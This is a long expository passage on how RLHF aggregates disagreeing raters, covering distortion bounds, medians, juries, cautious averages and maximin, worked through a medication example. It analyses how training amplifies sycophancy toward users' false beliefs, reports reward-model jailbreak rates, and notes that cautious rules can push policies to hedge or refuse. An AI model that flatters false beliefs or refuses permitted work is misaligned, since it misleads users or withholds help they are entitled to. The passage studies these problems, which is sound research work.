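In their proof, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The majority value the special response at 0 and every other response slightly above 0. They choose the group sizes so that every pair of responses splits the population 50:50. The special response has a much higher average value than the rest, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

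For example, if a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34, so the best guarantee is 43% of the achievable average.

Standard RLHF can do worse. Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, its distortion can grow at least in proportion to k, but is at most the square of the limit above. That square is about 5.5 when k is 4.6. With a cap on the KL divergence from the starting model, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with k.

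A small example shows how the cap can cause harm. Suppose k is 5, and 97% of users value response P at 0.2, Q at 0 and R at 1. The other 3% value Q at 1, and P and R at 0. Nearly every comparison in the data is between R and either P or Q. P beats R 3.2% of the time, and Q beats R 3.6% of the time because the minority reliably choose Q. The pooled model therefore ranks Q above P. R still ranks first, so this would do no harm if the policy could write R. But if the starting model almost never writes R, the cap limits the policy to P and Q, and it moves to Q even though Q's average value is 0.03 and P's is 0.19.

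Gölz and colleagues also analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy within the same distance of the starting model would beat more than half the time. The method's distortion equals the lower limit, with or without the cap and regardless of which pairs the raters saw. This is a strong guarantee, but it concerns the average value of what people want now. In the tablets example, A wins 79% of pooled comparisons with B and 71% of those with C, so Nash learning without a penalty would also produce a policy that gives response A, telling the user that stopping is fine.

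The limit comes from having one comparison per user. If a developer has many comparisons from one person and knows they came from the same person, a Bradley-Terry model can recover that person's values up to an added constant. If the developer does this for everyone, they can compute the average, and the distortion falls to 1. Having two or more comparisons from each user isn't enough by itself. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still holds for any method that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response head to head. Standard RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. To avoid the limit, a method has to use the information about which comparisons came from the same person.

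A rater-conditioned model does use those links, and the average is probably the rater setting least affected by sparse data. An error in one person's estimated weights matters a lot if the developer sets the model to that person, but much less if the developer averages over a thousand people. Shrinkage is also harmless here if it pulls each rater's weights towards the true mean, but if it pulls them towards a pooled fit, the average moves back towards the Borda ranking.

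Even perfect estimates would not solve the problem of scale, because Gölz and colleagues can recover each person's values only by assuming that k is the same for everyone.

### Averaging without knowing the raters

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the average from anonymous comparisons by assuming more about how people differ. They first show that when reward is linear in the features and the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model points in the direction of a weighted mean of the raters' coefficients. Each rater's weight is proportional to p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the chance that they pick a given response. This quantity is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.02 for someone who picks their preferred response 98% of the time. Pooled training therefore gives the raters with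 the strongest preferences the least weight per point of reward.

The sign estimator differs from ordinary training only in its loss. Ordinary training fits the model to how often each response wins, while the sign estimator scores the model only on whether it ranks the winner higher. The best fit therefore agrees with the majority on as many pairs as possible. This recovers the order of the average rewards if raters' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each group that likes a response more than average, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. It doesn't recover how far apart the rewards are, so the developer has to set the strength of training separately.

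Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how each would choose between pairs of chatbot responses. With 200,000 training comparisons, the pooled model disagreed with the true average on roughly 13% of pairs and the sign estimator on under 8%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts raters into clusters and fits a reward model to each one, even though only the clustering method used data on which comparisons came from the same person. Using raters' identities therefore doesn't always help more than making a good assumption, at least when each simulated person supplies only five comparisons.

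However, symmetry fails in the cases where an expert matters most. A group of four mild enthusiasts and one strongly opposed specialist is about as asymmetric as possible. With the specialist's rewards doubled, the average favours C, but four of the five raters still prefer A to C, and the sign estimator would also rank A above C.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead compare pooled training to a lottery that draws a random rater for each question and follows that person's choice. The two give every rater the same expected benefit if rewards are linear in the features and the model chooses between two options with the probability its reward implies, on the same mix of questions that the raters saw. If A and C were the only options, this model would give A 71% of the time. A policy trained on the same reward with a small β would give A almost every time.

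The lottery also shows that pooled training weights raters by how many comparisons they made. Someone who rates 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who rates 100. When averaging rewards, the developer can count raters equally, because the developer knows who made each comparison.

In the worst case, following random raters loses almost all the benefit that the best policy for the average would give. As with the Pell Grant, this happens when a few people care intensely and most others lean mildly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find that pattern in four sets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, and the losses were limited. But even the policy that was best for the average harmed some people. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses would have been better off if the model had picked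 between the options at random.

Raters who know how a developer will use their answers may also try to influence the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues find no such reason in their two-option setting when raters choose without random error, since voting for the option they like less can only make that option more likely. Averaging rewards gives raters a reason to exaggerate even with two options, because a rater who barely prefers one style can pick it every time and the model will infer a strong preference.

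### When an average approaches careful judgment

Combining raters helps most when they make different mistakes. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. With 25 such raters, it is right 98% of the time.

Averaging rewards differs a little from counting votes, because random slips like Anna's already cancel out within her own data. Averaging across people is needed only for mistakes like Ben's, which he repeats. If five equally consistent raters each hold false beliefs about their own random 30% of topics, the average reward is right on 84% of topics.

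Raters often share false beliefs, so their errors are not independent. Suppose all the raters share a misconception that makes them wrong on 20% of questions, and on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each rater's accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters can't raise that above 80%. In the tablets example, adding a thousand people like the four ordinary raters would only shrink the specialist's share of the average.

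A developer can look for shared errors if some questions have verified answers. Two raters who are each right 70% of the time should both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors are independent. With the misconception just described, they would both be wrong on 21%. Measuring this before adding raters is useful because more people from the same background may repeat the error. It might be better to recruit someone trained differently or to give the existing raters the missing fact.

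When raters differ in taste, there may be no error for averaging to cancel. If people who like long summaries and people who like short ones would all keep their preferences after reflection, a policy that writes each length half the time gives each group the wrong length half the time. Someone could defend that compromise as fair, but it is no closer to what a careful rater would endorse for themselves.

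### How training enlarges a shared bias

A shared error also gets worse during policy training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out by how much. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief, as Response A does. Let g be 1 for a response that does this and 0 for one that doesn't. For the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β,

rate after training − rate before = Cov( g, e^(r/β) ) / Z,

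where the covariance is taken over responses from the starting model and Z is the mean of e^(r/β) over the same responses. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when sycophantic responses have a higher mean e^(r/β) than the others. Because the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards, a few very high-scoring sycophantic responses can be enough, even if sycophantic responses score lower on average.

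In the tablets example with the average reward and β = 1, e^(r/β) is 13.5 for A and averages 4.6 for B and C, and Z is 7.6. The starting model writes A a third of the time. The covariance is 1/3 × 2/3 × (13.5 − 4.6), or about 2.0, and dividing by Z gives an increase of 26 percentage points, from 33% to 59%.

Starting from a model that rarely writes A offers some protection. If the model wrote A 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between B and C, training would raise the share of A to 2.9%. But the protection depends on the penalty, and at β = 0.25 the share would reach 18%.

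Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, then average across pairs. If raters fit a Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when this average is positive. This holds whether raters prefer agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception.

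Shapira and colleagues measured how common this is by adding a hint of the user's wrong answer to factual questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is X. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring response from larger and larger sets written by another language model increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

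The experiment used existing reward models and didn't compare ways of combining raters. But the formula depends only on the reward, so it applies to both an average of individual rewards and a pooled model.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every response that endorses the false belief. In the tablets example, subtracting 1.07 points brings A back to 33%, its rate in the starting model, so one user in three would still get the answer that stopping is fine. The correction also applies only where the user's belief is false, and the developer has to learn that from a source other than the raters who missed it.

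## Can a chosen panel, a median or a cautious average do better?

In the tablets example, averaging selects Response A, which tells users that stopping is fine, because only one rater in five is a specialist. If a share q of the raters were specialists, A would average 4 − 7q, B would average 3q, and C would average 2. C would overtake A once q passed 2/7, or about 29%. A developer who trusts the specialist but doesn't want to let one person decide alone can reserve places for specialists on a panel. They can also replace the mean with a rule that lets a minority of a chosen size block a response.

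### A jury of predicted raters

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) developed the panel approach to detect toxic comments. They used a public dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Five people rated each comment, and each person rated at least 20 comments. When Gordon and colleagues reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, raters disagreed 35.9% of the time.

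They trained a model to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. It takes in the comment, the rater's identity and the groups the rater belongs to, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Group membership helps when a person has supplied few ratings, and the identity lets the model learn how that person differs from others in their groups.

Whoever deploys the model then describes who should fill each seat on a jury, usually of twelve. For every comment, the program randomly draws people who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median of their averages. For yes-or-no classification, each jury takes a majority vote instead. The program also reports how the juries split, for example that 85% of them would call a comment toxic.

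Taking the median across juries limits the damage from a few bad predictions. If the model's prediction for one person in a pool of 600 is absurd, only 2% of twelve-person juries include that person, so the median jury hardly changes. Gordon and colleagues note that this works less well if the model makes the same mistake about most jurors.

In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries of raters. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people found among the dataset's raters, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Reserving one seat in twelve for a group that makes up 0.3% of raters multiplies its share by about 28, to 8.3%. The group's roughly 50 members in the dataset would then supply a twelfth of every verdict.

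The moderators' juries changed 14% of classifications. The model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model that makes one prediction for everyone. Modelling individuals also reduced the average error in predicting the combined label from 0.41 to 0.27.

The 14% measures how much the choice of jury matters, not how much it improves the classifications, because the study had no independent standard for which comments were toxic. Gordon and colleagues also trained no policy and only classified existing comments. Training a policy on a predicted jury's scores would add the risk of over-optimization.

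To use a jury in policy training, a developer could replace the predicted toxicity rating with r(x, y, u). In the tablets example, a jury with three specialists among its twelve members gives A an average of 2.25, so A beats C. C wins with four specialists, and B wins with nine. If the developer draws all twelve jurors at random from a population with one specialist in five, 79% of juries prefer A to C. The other 21% would at least show the developer that the result depends on who is on the jury.

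Gordon and colleagues suggest giving a group more seats because its members may know more, as doctors with particular training may about an ambiguous scan, or because they may have more at stake, as women and Black people do with online harassment. Knowledge can bring a verdict closer to careful judgment on the checkable reading, and a developer can test for it with checked labels. Having more at stake is a reason to give people a say, whether or not they judge more accurately.

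Another important difference from a real jury is that real jurors hear evidence and talk to each other before they vote, whereas the model predicts what each person would say on reading the comment alone. In the tablets example, ordinary raters on the jury would still like A because nobody has told them about blood pressure, and the specialists could outvote them but would have no chance to persuade them.

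### Medians and raters who misreport

A developer could instead set each response's reward to the median of the raters' rewards. In the tablets example this gives 4 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so A wins by more than under the average. The specialist could score A at −3 or −3,000 without changing the result. Specialists would have to make up more than half of the raters, instead of 29%, before A lost.

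The same property is useful when the extreme rater is wrong or dishonest. Under the average, the specialist could get B chosen by exaggerating. Reporting −14, 3 and −6 for the three responses, instead of −3, 3 and 2, would change the averages to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The same exaggeration would not get B chosen under the median.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies how much damage such raters can do. In one example, all the raters but one value the same feature, such as accuracy, and one response has a lot of it. The remaining rater slightly prefers a response that is worthless to everyone else but has a lot of a feature nobody cares about, say emoji. This rater can get that response chosen by claiming to love emoji, provided the claimed preference is as strong as everyone else's combined. The average reward then falls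 almost to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can also gain by misreporting under MaxMin-RLHF.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Their proof treats the choice of response as an election and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if a deterministic voting rule is strategyproof and at least three candidates can win, it must always follow the same voter.

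Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and all of them value a shared second choice at just under 1. A method that follows one rater, such as setting the reward model to one expert, gives an average reward of about 0.01, while the shared second choice would give almost 1. Following one expert does stop the other raters from gaining by lying about which response they prefer, because only the expert's preference counts.

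Since exact strategyproofness costs so much, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that only approximates it, the pessimistic median. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and has four steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights to that rater's own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, which is wider when the comparisons leave more doubt.
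3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median of each feature's weight across raters.
4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it gets under any of those medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

If d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, the bound on what a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). It also depends on how well the comparisons cover the responses that a policy might write. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a similar coverage factor, the chosen policy falls short of the best average reward by at most

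√(d/k) + k · √(d/n).

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second, so if the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. With 100 raters and 32 features, that term falls to 1 only when each rater has made 320,000 comparisons. Bounds like this are often much looser than what happens in practice, but nobody could collect that many comparisons from one person.

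The guarantees also assume that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The tablets example breaks this assumption, because no response is both as comforting as A and as accurate as B. Even with perfect data, the median weights are those of an ordinary rater, 1 for comfort and 0 for accuracy, so the pessimistic median would choose A.

More raters would not help, although the bound implies they should. Its first term comes from a lemma that the median of many raters' weights approaches their mean, which holds if the weights are spread symmetrically. But if one rater in five has a weight of 1 on accuracy and the rest have 0, the mean is 0.2 and the median stays at 0 however many raters the developer adds. The sign estimator has the same weakness.

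How much protection a developer needs from dishonest raters depends on who the raters are. A contractor who will never use the chatbot has little reason to lie about which summary is better. Users, companies and political groups may have a lot to gain from lying if they know their comparisons will shape what a widely used chatbot writes.

### From the average towards the minimum

The median makes it harder for a minority to stop a response. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe a family of rules that can make it easier. For N raters with rewards r₁ to r_N for the same response, the combined reward is

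(1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σᵢ exp( α · rᵢ ) ).

At α = 0 the developer uses the ordinary average, which is the formula's limit as α approaches 0. As α becomes more negative, low rewards count for more, and in the limit only the lowest matters. Positive values favour high rewards in the same way. The table applies the formula to the tablets example. It also shows how often a trained policy would write A if β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three responses.

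| α | Response A | Response B | Response C | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 2.60 | 0.60 | 2.00 | 59.4% |
| −0.1 | 2.15 | 0.53 | 2.00 | 48.7% |
| −0.13 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 2.00 | 44.9% |
| −0.5 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 2.00 | 10.1% |
| −1 | −1.39 | 0.21 | 2.00 | 2.8% |
| Minimum | −3.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.6% |

A little caution is enough to move the choice from A to C, which happens at about α = −0.13. The bottom row has less of A than the 13.6% under maximin earlier, because this formula takes the lowest reward for each response separately instead of scoring whole policies.

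Unlike the average, a cautious rule depends on constants that nobody can learn from comparisons. At α = −1, adding 10 to all the specialist's rewards would put A back in first place, with 4.21 against 2.22 for C. The scale of the rewards also matters, because if every rater answered twice as consistently, the rewards would double and the choice would move to C at half the value of α.

The rule can also let a tiny minority decide the outcome. At α = −1, C beats A once 0.6% of raters score the responses as the specialist does.

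This makes misreporting more tempting. Park and colleagues give an example in which raters divide 100% between two responses according to how much they like each. One rater gives the responses 60% and 40%, while everyone else gives them 20% and 80%. The combining rule takes the lowest share for each response, 20% and 40%, and rescales them to about 33% and 67%. If the lone rater falsely reports about 87% and 13%, the result becomes 60% and 40%, which matches that rater's true preference.

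Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the harm their reports do to others, as some auctions do. Under their assumptions, each rater then does best by telling the truth. They suggest a government could collect the charge as a tax, or a company could deduct it from raters' pay. It's hard to see either working with volunteers. A specialist who is right about the tablets would also have to pay for overruling people who are wrong.

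They tried five values of α on summaries of Reddit posts, combining scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and presented examples of the resulting summaries. They didn't combine different people's rewards, so their experiments don't test how well the combined reward serves different raters.

### Penalising disagreement without knowing who disagrees

Park and colleagues' rules need a reward for each rater. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, tries to estimate how much raters disagree from anonymous comparisons. Instead of giving each response one score, the model gives it a distribution of possible scores. One version describes the distribution by its mean μ and standard deviation σ, and assumes that

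P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If μ₁ is 1 point above μ₂, the first response wins 92% of comparisons when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores instead.

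The developer can then train a policy on a low quantile of the distribution instead of its mean. With the normal version, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. If the model had learned the mean and standard deviation of the five raters' rewards in the tablets example, this quantile would be −3.9 for A, −2.2 for B and 2 for C. A has the highest mean but the lowest quantile because its rewards vary the most.

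Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset in which raters had been instructed to pick the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model wasn't given the instruction behind each comparison. They then had it score pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate is how often the model scored the harmful response higher, and helpfulness accuracy is how often it scored the response that raters had found more helpful higher on ordinary prompts.

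| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

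Switching the categorical model from its mean to its 0.01 quantile cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its helpfulness accuracy. An ordinary model trained on the same data had a jailbreak rate of 25.1%, so part of that drop only made up for the categorical model's higher rate at its mean. Compared with the ordinary model, the categorical model at its 0.01 quantile had roughly half the jailbreak rate and 2 points lower helpfulness accuracy.

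These are choices by a reward model in 2023, and Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a policy on it. The raters also disagreed because their instructions differed, so the result doesn't show how the method handles people who disagree because they know or want different things. It does resemble the tablets case in one way: the raters who judged harmlessness were looking for something the other raters had not been asked to consider, and the low quantile gave their objections more weight.

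The method can't distinguish a response that divides people from one that confuses them, because careless choices also widen the estimated distribution. It also treats the scores of the two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. A rater-conditioned model avoids the second problem. The developer can calculate r(x, y, u) for every rater and see how the rewards are spread and who objects.

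### When disagreement is a reason for caution

These rules differ most clearly in how many raters must object to stop a response. The table gives the share of raters who must score the responses as the specialist does for C to replace A.

| Rule for combining raters | Share needed to stop A |
|---|---|
| Median | more than 50% |
| Average | more than 29% |
| Park and colleagues' rule, α = −0.5 | more than 5% |
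| 0.01 quantile of the raters' rewards | more than 1% |
| Park and colleagues' rule, α = −1 | more than 0.6% |
| Minimum | any single rater |

In the tablets example, a cautious rule with a low threshold leads to C. The average also favours C, but only after the ordinary raters are taught more about blood pressure.

But suppose a parent asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Most raters give 4 to a response that says it doesn't, while a few who believe the myth give it −3. Everyone gives 2 to a response that only suggests talking to a doctor. These are the same rewards that A and C received, so no rule that uses only the rewards can treat the two cases differently. Any such rule that stops A when 1% of raters object will also replace the correct answer about vaccines with the vague one. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs to know which raters are right, from checked labels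 or some other outside source.

A developer without that knowledge might still prefer caution if one mistake would be much worse than the other. Wrongly telling someone to stop their tablets could lead to a stroke, while unnecessarily sending them to a doctor wastes an appointment. But that argument depends on the facts of each case, and the sizes of raters' rewards are a poor guide to those facts. A vague answer about vaccines could also do serious harm if a parent then decides not to vaccinate.

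On matters of taste, caution often produces something nobody especially wants. In Shirali and colleagues' example of people who want summaries of different lengths, the ordinary average favours short and long summaries over medium ones. A cautious average with α below about −0.21 puts medium summaries first, because everyone gives them a 1 and nobody gives them a 0. The people with strong preferences would each give a 4 to a summary of the length they like, and more reflection wouldn't make them want a medium one.

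Bland responses become more likely as the policy gets more freedom over what it writes. Raters find little to object to in a response that says very little, so a policy trained to avoid objections may learn to hedge or refuse. As an extreme example, the reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained only on harmlessness data rarely gave a harmful response the higher score, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response.

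A safer use of disagreement is to decide which answers need checking. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers look closely at responses with a wide estimated spread. A developer could also have raters judge those responses again with sources to consult. If the ordinary raters turn against A after reading about blood pressure, the specialist's objection was a good reason for caution. If the objectors to the vaccine answer change their minds, or can't support their objection when others check it, the developer has reason to reward the plain answer.

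## What does maximin training do, and is its worst-off group well defined?

Under maximin, the developer works out how each group of raters fares across all the prompts the policy answers, then trains the policy for the group that fares worst. A cautious rule scores one response at a time, so a few objectors can block a response even if the policy serves them well on everything else. To use maximin, the developer has to know who belongs to each group and what each group wants, and also needs a way to compare outcomes between groups, which is the hardest part.

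### From raters to groups to a policy

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed, uses two algorithms. One sorts raters into clusters by expectation-maximization. The developer chooses how many clusters there will be and starts with a reward model for each. The program then repeats two steps until the results settle:

1. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to all of that rater's recorded choices. Do this with every reward model, and put the rater in the cluster whose model gives the largest product.
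2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the raters now in its cluster.

Suppose one reward model already matches the ordinary raters in the tablets example and another matches the specialist. A new rater prefers both C (urges a talk with the doctor) and B (corrects bluntly) to A (reassures and agrees). The ordinary raters' model gives these two choices probabilities of 12% and 2%, for a product of about 0.2%. The product under the specialist's model is 99%, so the program groups the new rater with the specialist. It does this using only a record of which comparisons came from the same person, without data on anyone's job or background.

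However, every rater has to join some cluster. Someone who clicks carelessly might choose A over C but B over A, which fits neither model. The probabilities of those two choices multiply to 1.6% under the ordinary raters' model and 0.7% under the specialist's, so the program puts this person with the ordinary raters. The next refit then uses their choices as evidence of what ordinary raters like.

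The number of clusters also affects who gets protection. With only two, the split follows whatever divides raters most across all their comparisons. If that is answer length, the specialist is grouped with people who share their preference on length, and the cluster's reward mostly reflects those people's view of the tablets. Maximin then can't protect specialists as a group, because the clustering missed them. With many clusters, a few eccentric raters can get a cluster of their own.

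The other algorithm trains the policy. At each step, it estimates each group's expected reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for diverging from the starting model.

In the tablets example, a starting model that writes A, B and C equally often gives the ordinary raters an expected reward of 2 and the specialist 0.67. Training therefore begins with the specialist's reward, which moves the policy towards B. When the ordinary raters' expected reward drops below the specialist's, the program switches to the ordinary raters' reward. At β = 1 the policy settles at 13.6% A, 31.7% B and 54.7% C, where both groups have an expected reward of 1.64.

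The developer would get the same policy from a weighted average in which the ordinary group's reward counts for 51.5% and the specialist's for 48.5%. In a plain average over the five raters, the weights would be 80% and 20%. Maximin doesn't use group sizes, so the specialist would still get 48.5% if there were 4,000 ordinary raters instead of four.

### What the experiments compared

Chakraborty and colleagues first show why a pooled reward model can fail a minority. They prove that the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of group u is at least

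ε · (1 − η) / (4D),

where η is the group's share of the data and D limits the size of the features. With two groups, ε measures how far apart their choice probabilities are. If the group's share falls from 50% to 10%, the bound rises by a factor of 1.8.

In a small experiment, they trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. The training data had an 80% majority who preferred positive reviews and a 20% minority who preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier determined the majority's choices, and length alone determined the minority's. With a single reward model, the policy wrote very positive reviews that did not meet the minority's preference for brevity. With maximin, its reviews were both positive and short.

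This was an easy case. The majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short positive review pleased everyone. But in the tablets example, no response can give both the ordinary raters and the specialist what they like best.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following written instructions for three pairs of groups. In the first pair, P1, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The second pair, P2, contrasted concise answers with very informative ones, and the third, P3, contrasted friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. For each pair, the training data had 30 simulated users from each group, and after four rounds the clustering had assigned all of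 them to the correct group.

Chakraborty and colleagues then varied the ratio of the two groups in P1 and tested a single reward model on each group's choices. With equal numbers, it predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the second group became a minority, accuracy on its choices fell to 48.8% at a ratio of 2:1, 45.2% at 6:1 and 42.0% at 10:1, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 71% and 73%.

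The two groups can't have made consistently opposite choices, even though their instructions sound like opposites, because a single reward model reached 66.8% and 70.4% accuracy on them. When the groups disagree on a pair, the model can be right for only one of them. If both groups judged the same pairs, they must therefore have agreed on at least 37% of them.

For the final test, GPT-4 compared each trained policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's instruction. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won. In the 10:1 data, the second group in each pair is the minority.

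| Training | P1, school student | P1, PhD student | P2, concise | P2, informative | P3, friendly | P3, unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Maximin policies raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the 10:1 policies. But the data for clustering were evenly split, so the two sets of policies differ in data as well as method. The balanced policies are the fairer comparison, and maximin's lead over them is 8 points for P1's PhD group and 3 points or less for the other five groups.

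Each win rate is based on 50 prompts, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way. Maximin beat the balanced policy for all six groups, which is mildly encouraging, but the 8-point lead could easily be luck. GPT-4 both supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so the experiment shows at most that the method can satisfy six instructions as GPT-4 interprets them.

Maximin differs from single-reward training in two ways. It learns a separate reward for each group, and it optimizes the policy for whichever group is worse off. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't include a baseline policy trained on the plain average of the two groups' rewards, so their results don't show which change mattered. Maximin did slightly better for both groups in every pair, which suggests that learning separate rewards may account for much of the gain, since a rule for settling conflicts would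 normally help one group at the other's expense.

### When the minority supplies little data

Each group's reward model needs enough comparisons from that group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. Maximin served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and the two groups came close to parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%. Training still targeted the worst-off group, but it used a poor estimate of what that group wanted.

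The proposed remedy uses reward features, with one set of weights per group instead of per individual. Training also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected rewards before identifying the worst-off group.

With a separate reward model for each group, the bound on a group's estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N_u, where N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for their method that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the total number of comparisons. For a group that supplied 1% of the data, that would make the bound a tenth as large. The improvement looks optimistic, because a group's weights on the shared features can still be learned only from its own choices.

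The tests covered film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue, in which the model replies once. Programmed rules set the groups' preferences in the first two tasks. In the film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% of its weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the maths problems, the majority gave 80% of its weight to brevity, the minority gave 80% to step-by-step explanation, and both gave the remaining 20% to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

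| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, and neither shared features nor separate models came close to that on maths. On reviews, shared features did better than separate models at every minority share of the data tested. On maths, they did better only up to a 10% share, and separate models did better at 15% and 20%. The maths results are erratic, since separate models scored higher when the minority supplied 1% of the data than when it supplied 5%.

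### Weighting groups by their loss

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on DPO, so it needs no separate reward models. The policy's implied reward for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. The method uses these implied rewards to compute how well the policy predicts each group's choices, with the same −log σ loss as an ordinary reward model. The group with the highest average loss counts as the worst off.

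The program keeps a weight for each group. After each comparison, it increases the weight of the group that made it, by more when the loss is higher, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The policy update is proportional to that group's weight. Suppose one group's average loss stays at 0.7 and another's at 0.3, with a step size of 0.1 for the weights. After 50 comparisons, the first group would typically have about seven times the weight of the second. A correction for group size keeps large groups from gaining weight just because they supply more comparisons.

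Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that attending only to the worst case can hurt average performance, so they add a dial, χ, between the two:

(1 − χ) · (average loss over groups) + χ · (highest loss of any group).

At χ = 0 this is ordinary training with chosen group weights, and at χ = 1 it optimizes only for the worst case. It lets the developer choose a degree of caution, as do the rules between the mean and the minimum that Park and colleagues proposed. Park and colleagues don't say how to choose that degree.

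One test trained Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, on answers to opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each comparison paired a country's most popular answer with another answer chosen at random, and the model learned to rank the popular answer higher. Averaged over five runs, the robust method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training did, and narrowed the gap between countries. It did this by giving more weight to two countries whose answers the model had predicted badly from the start.

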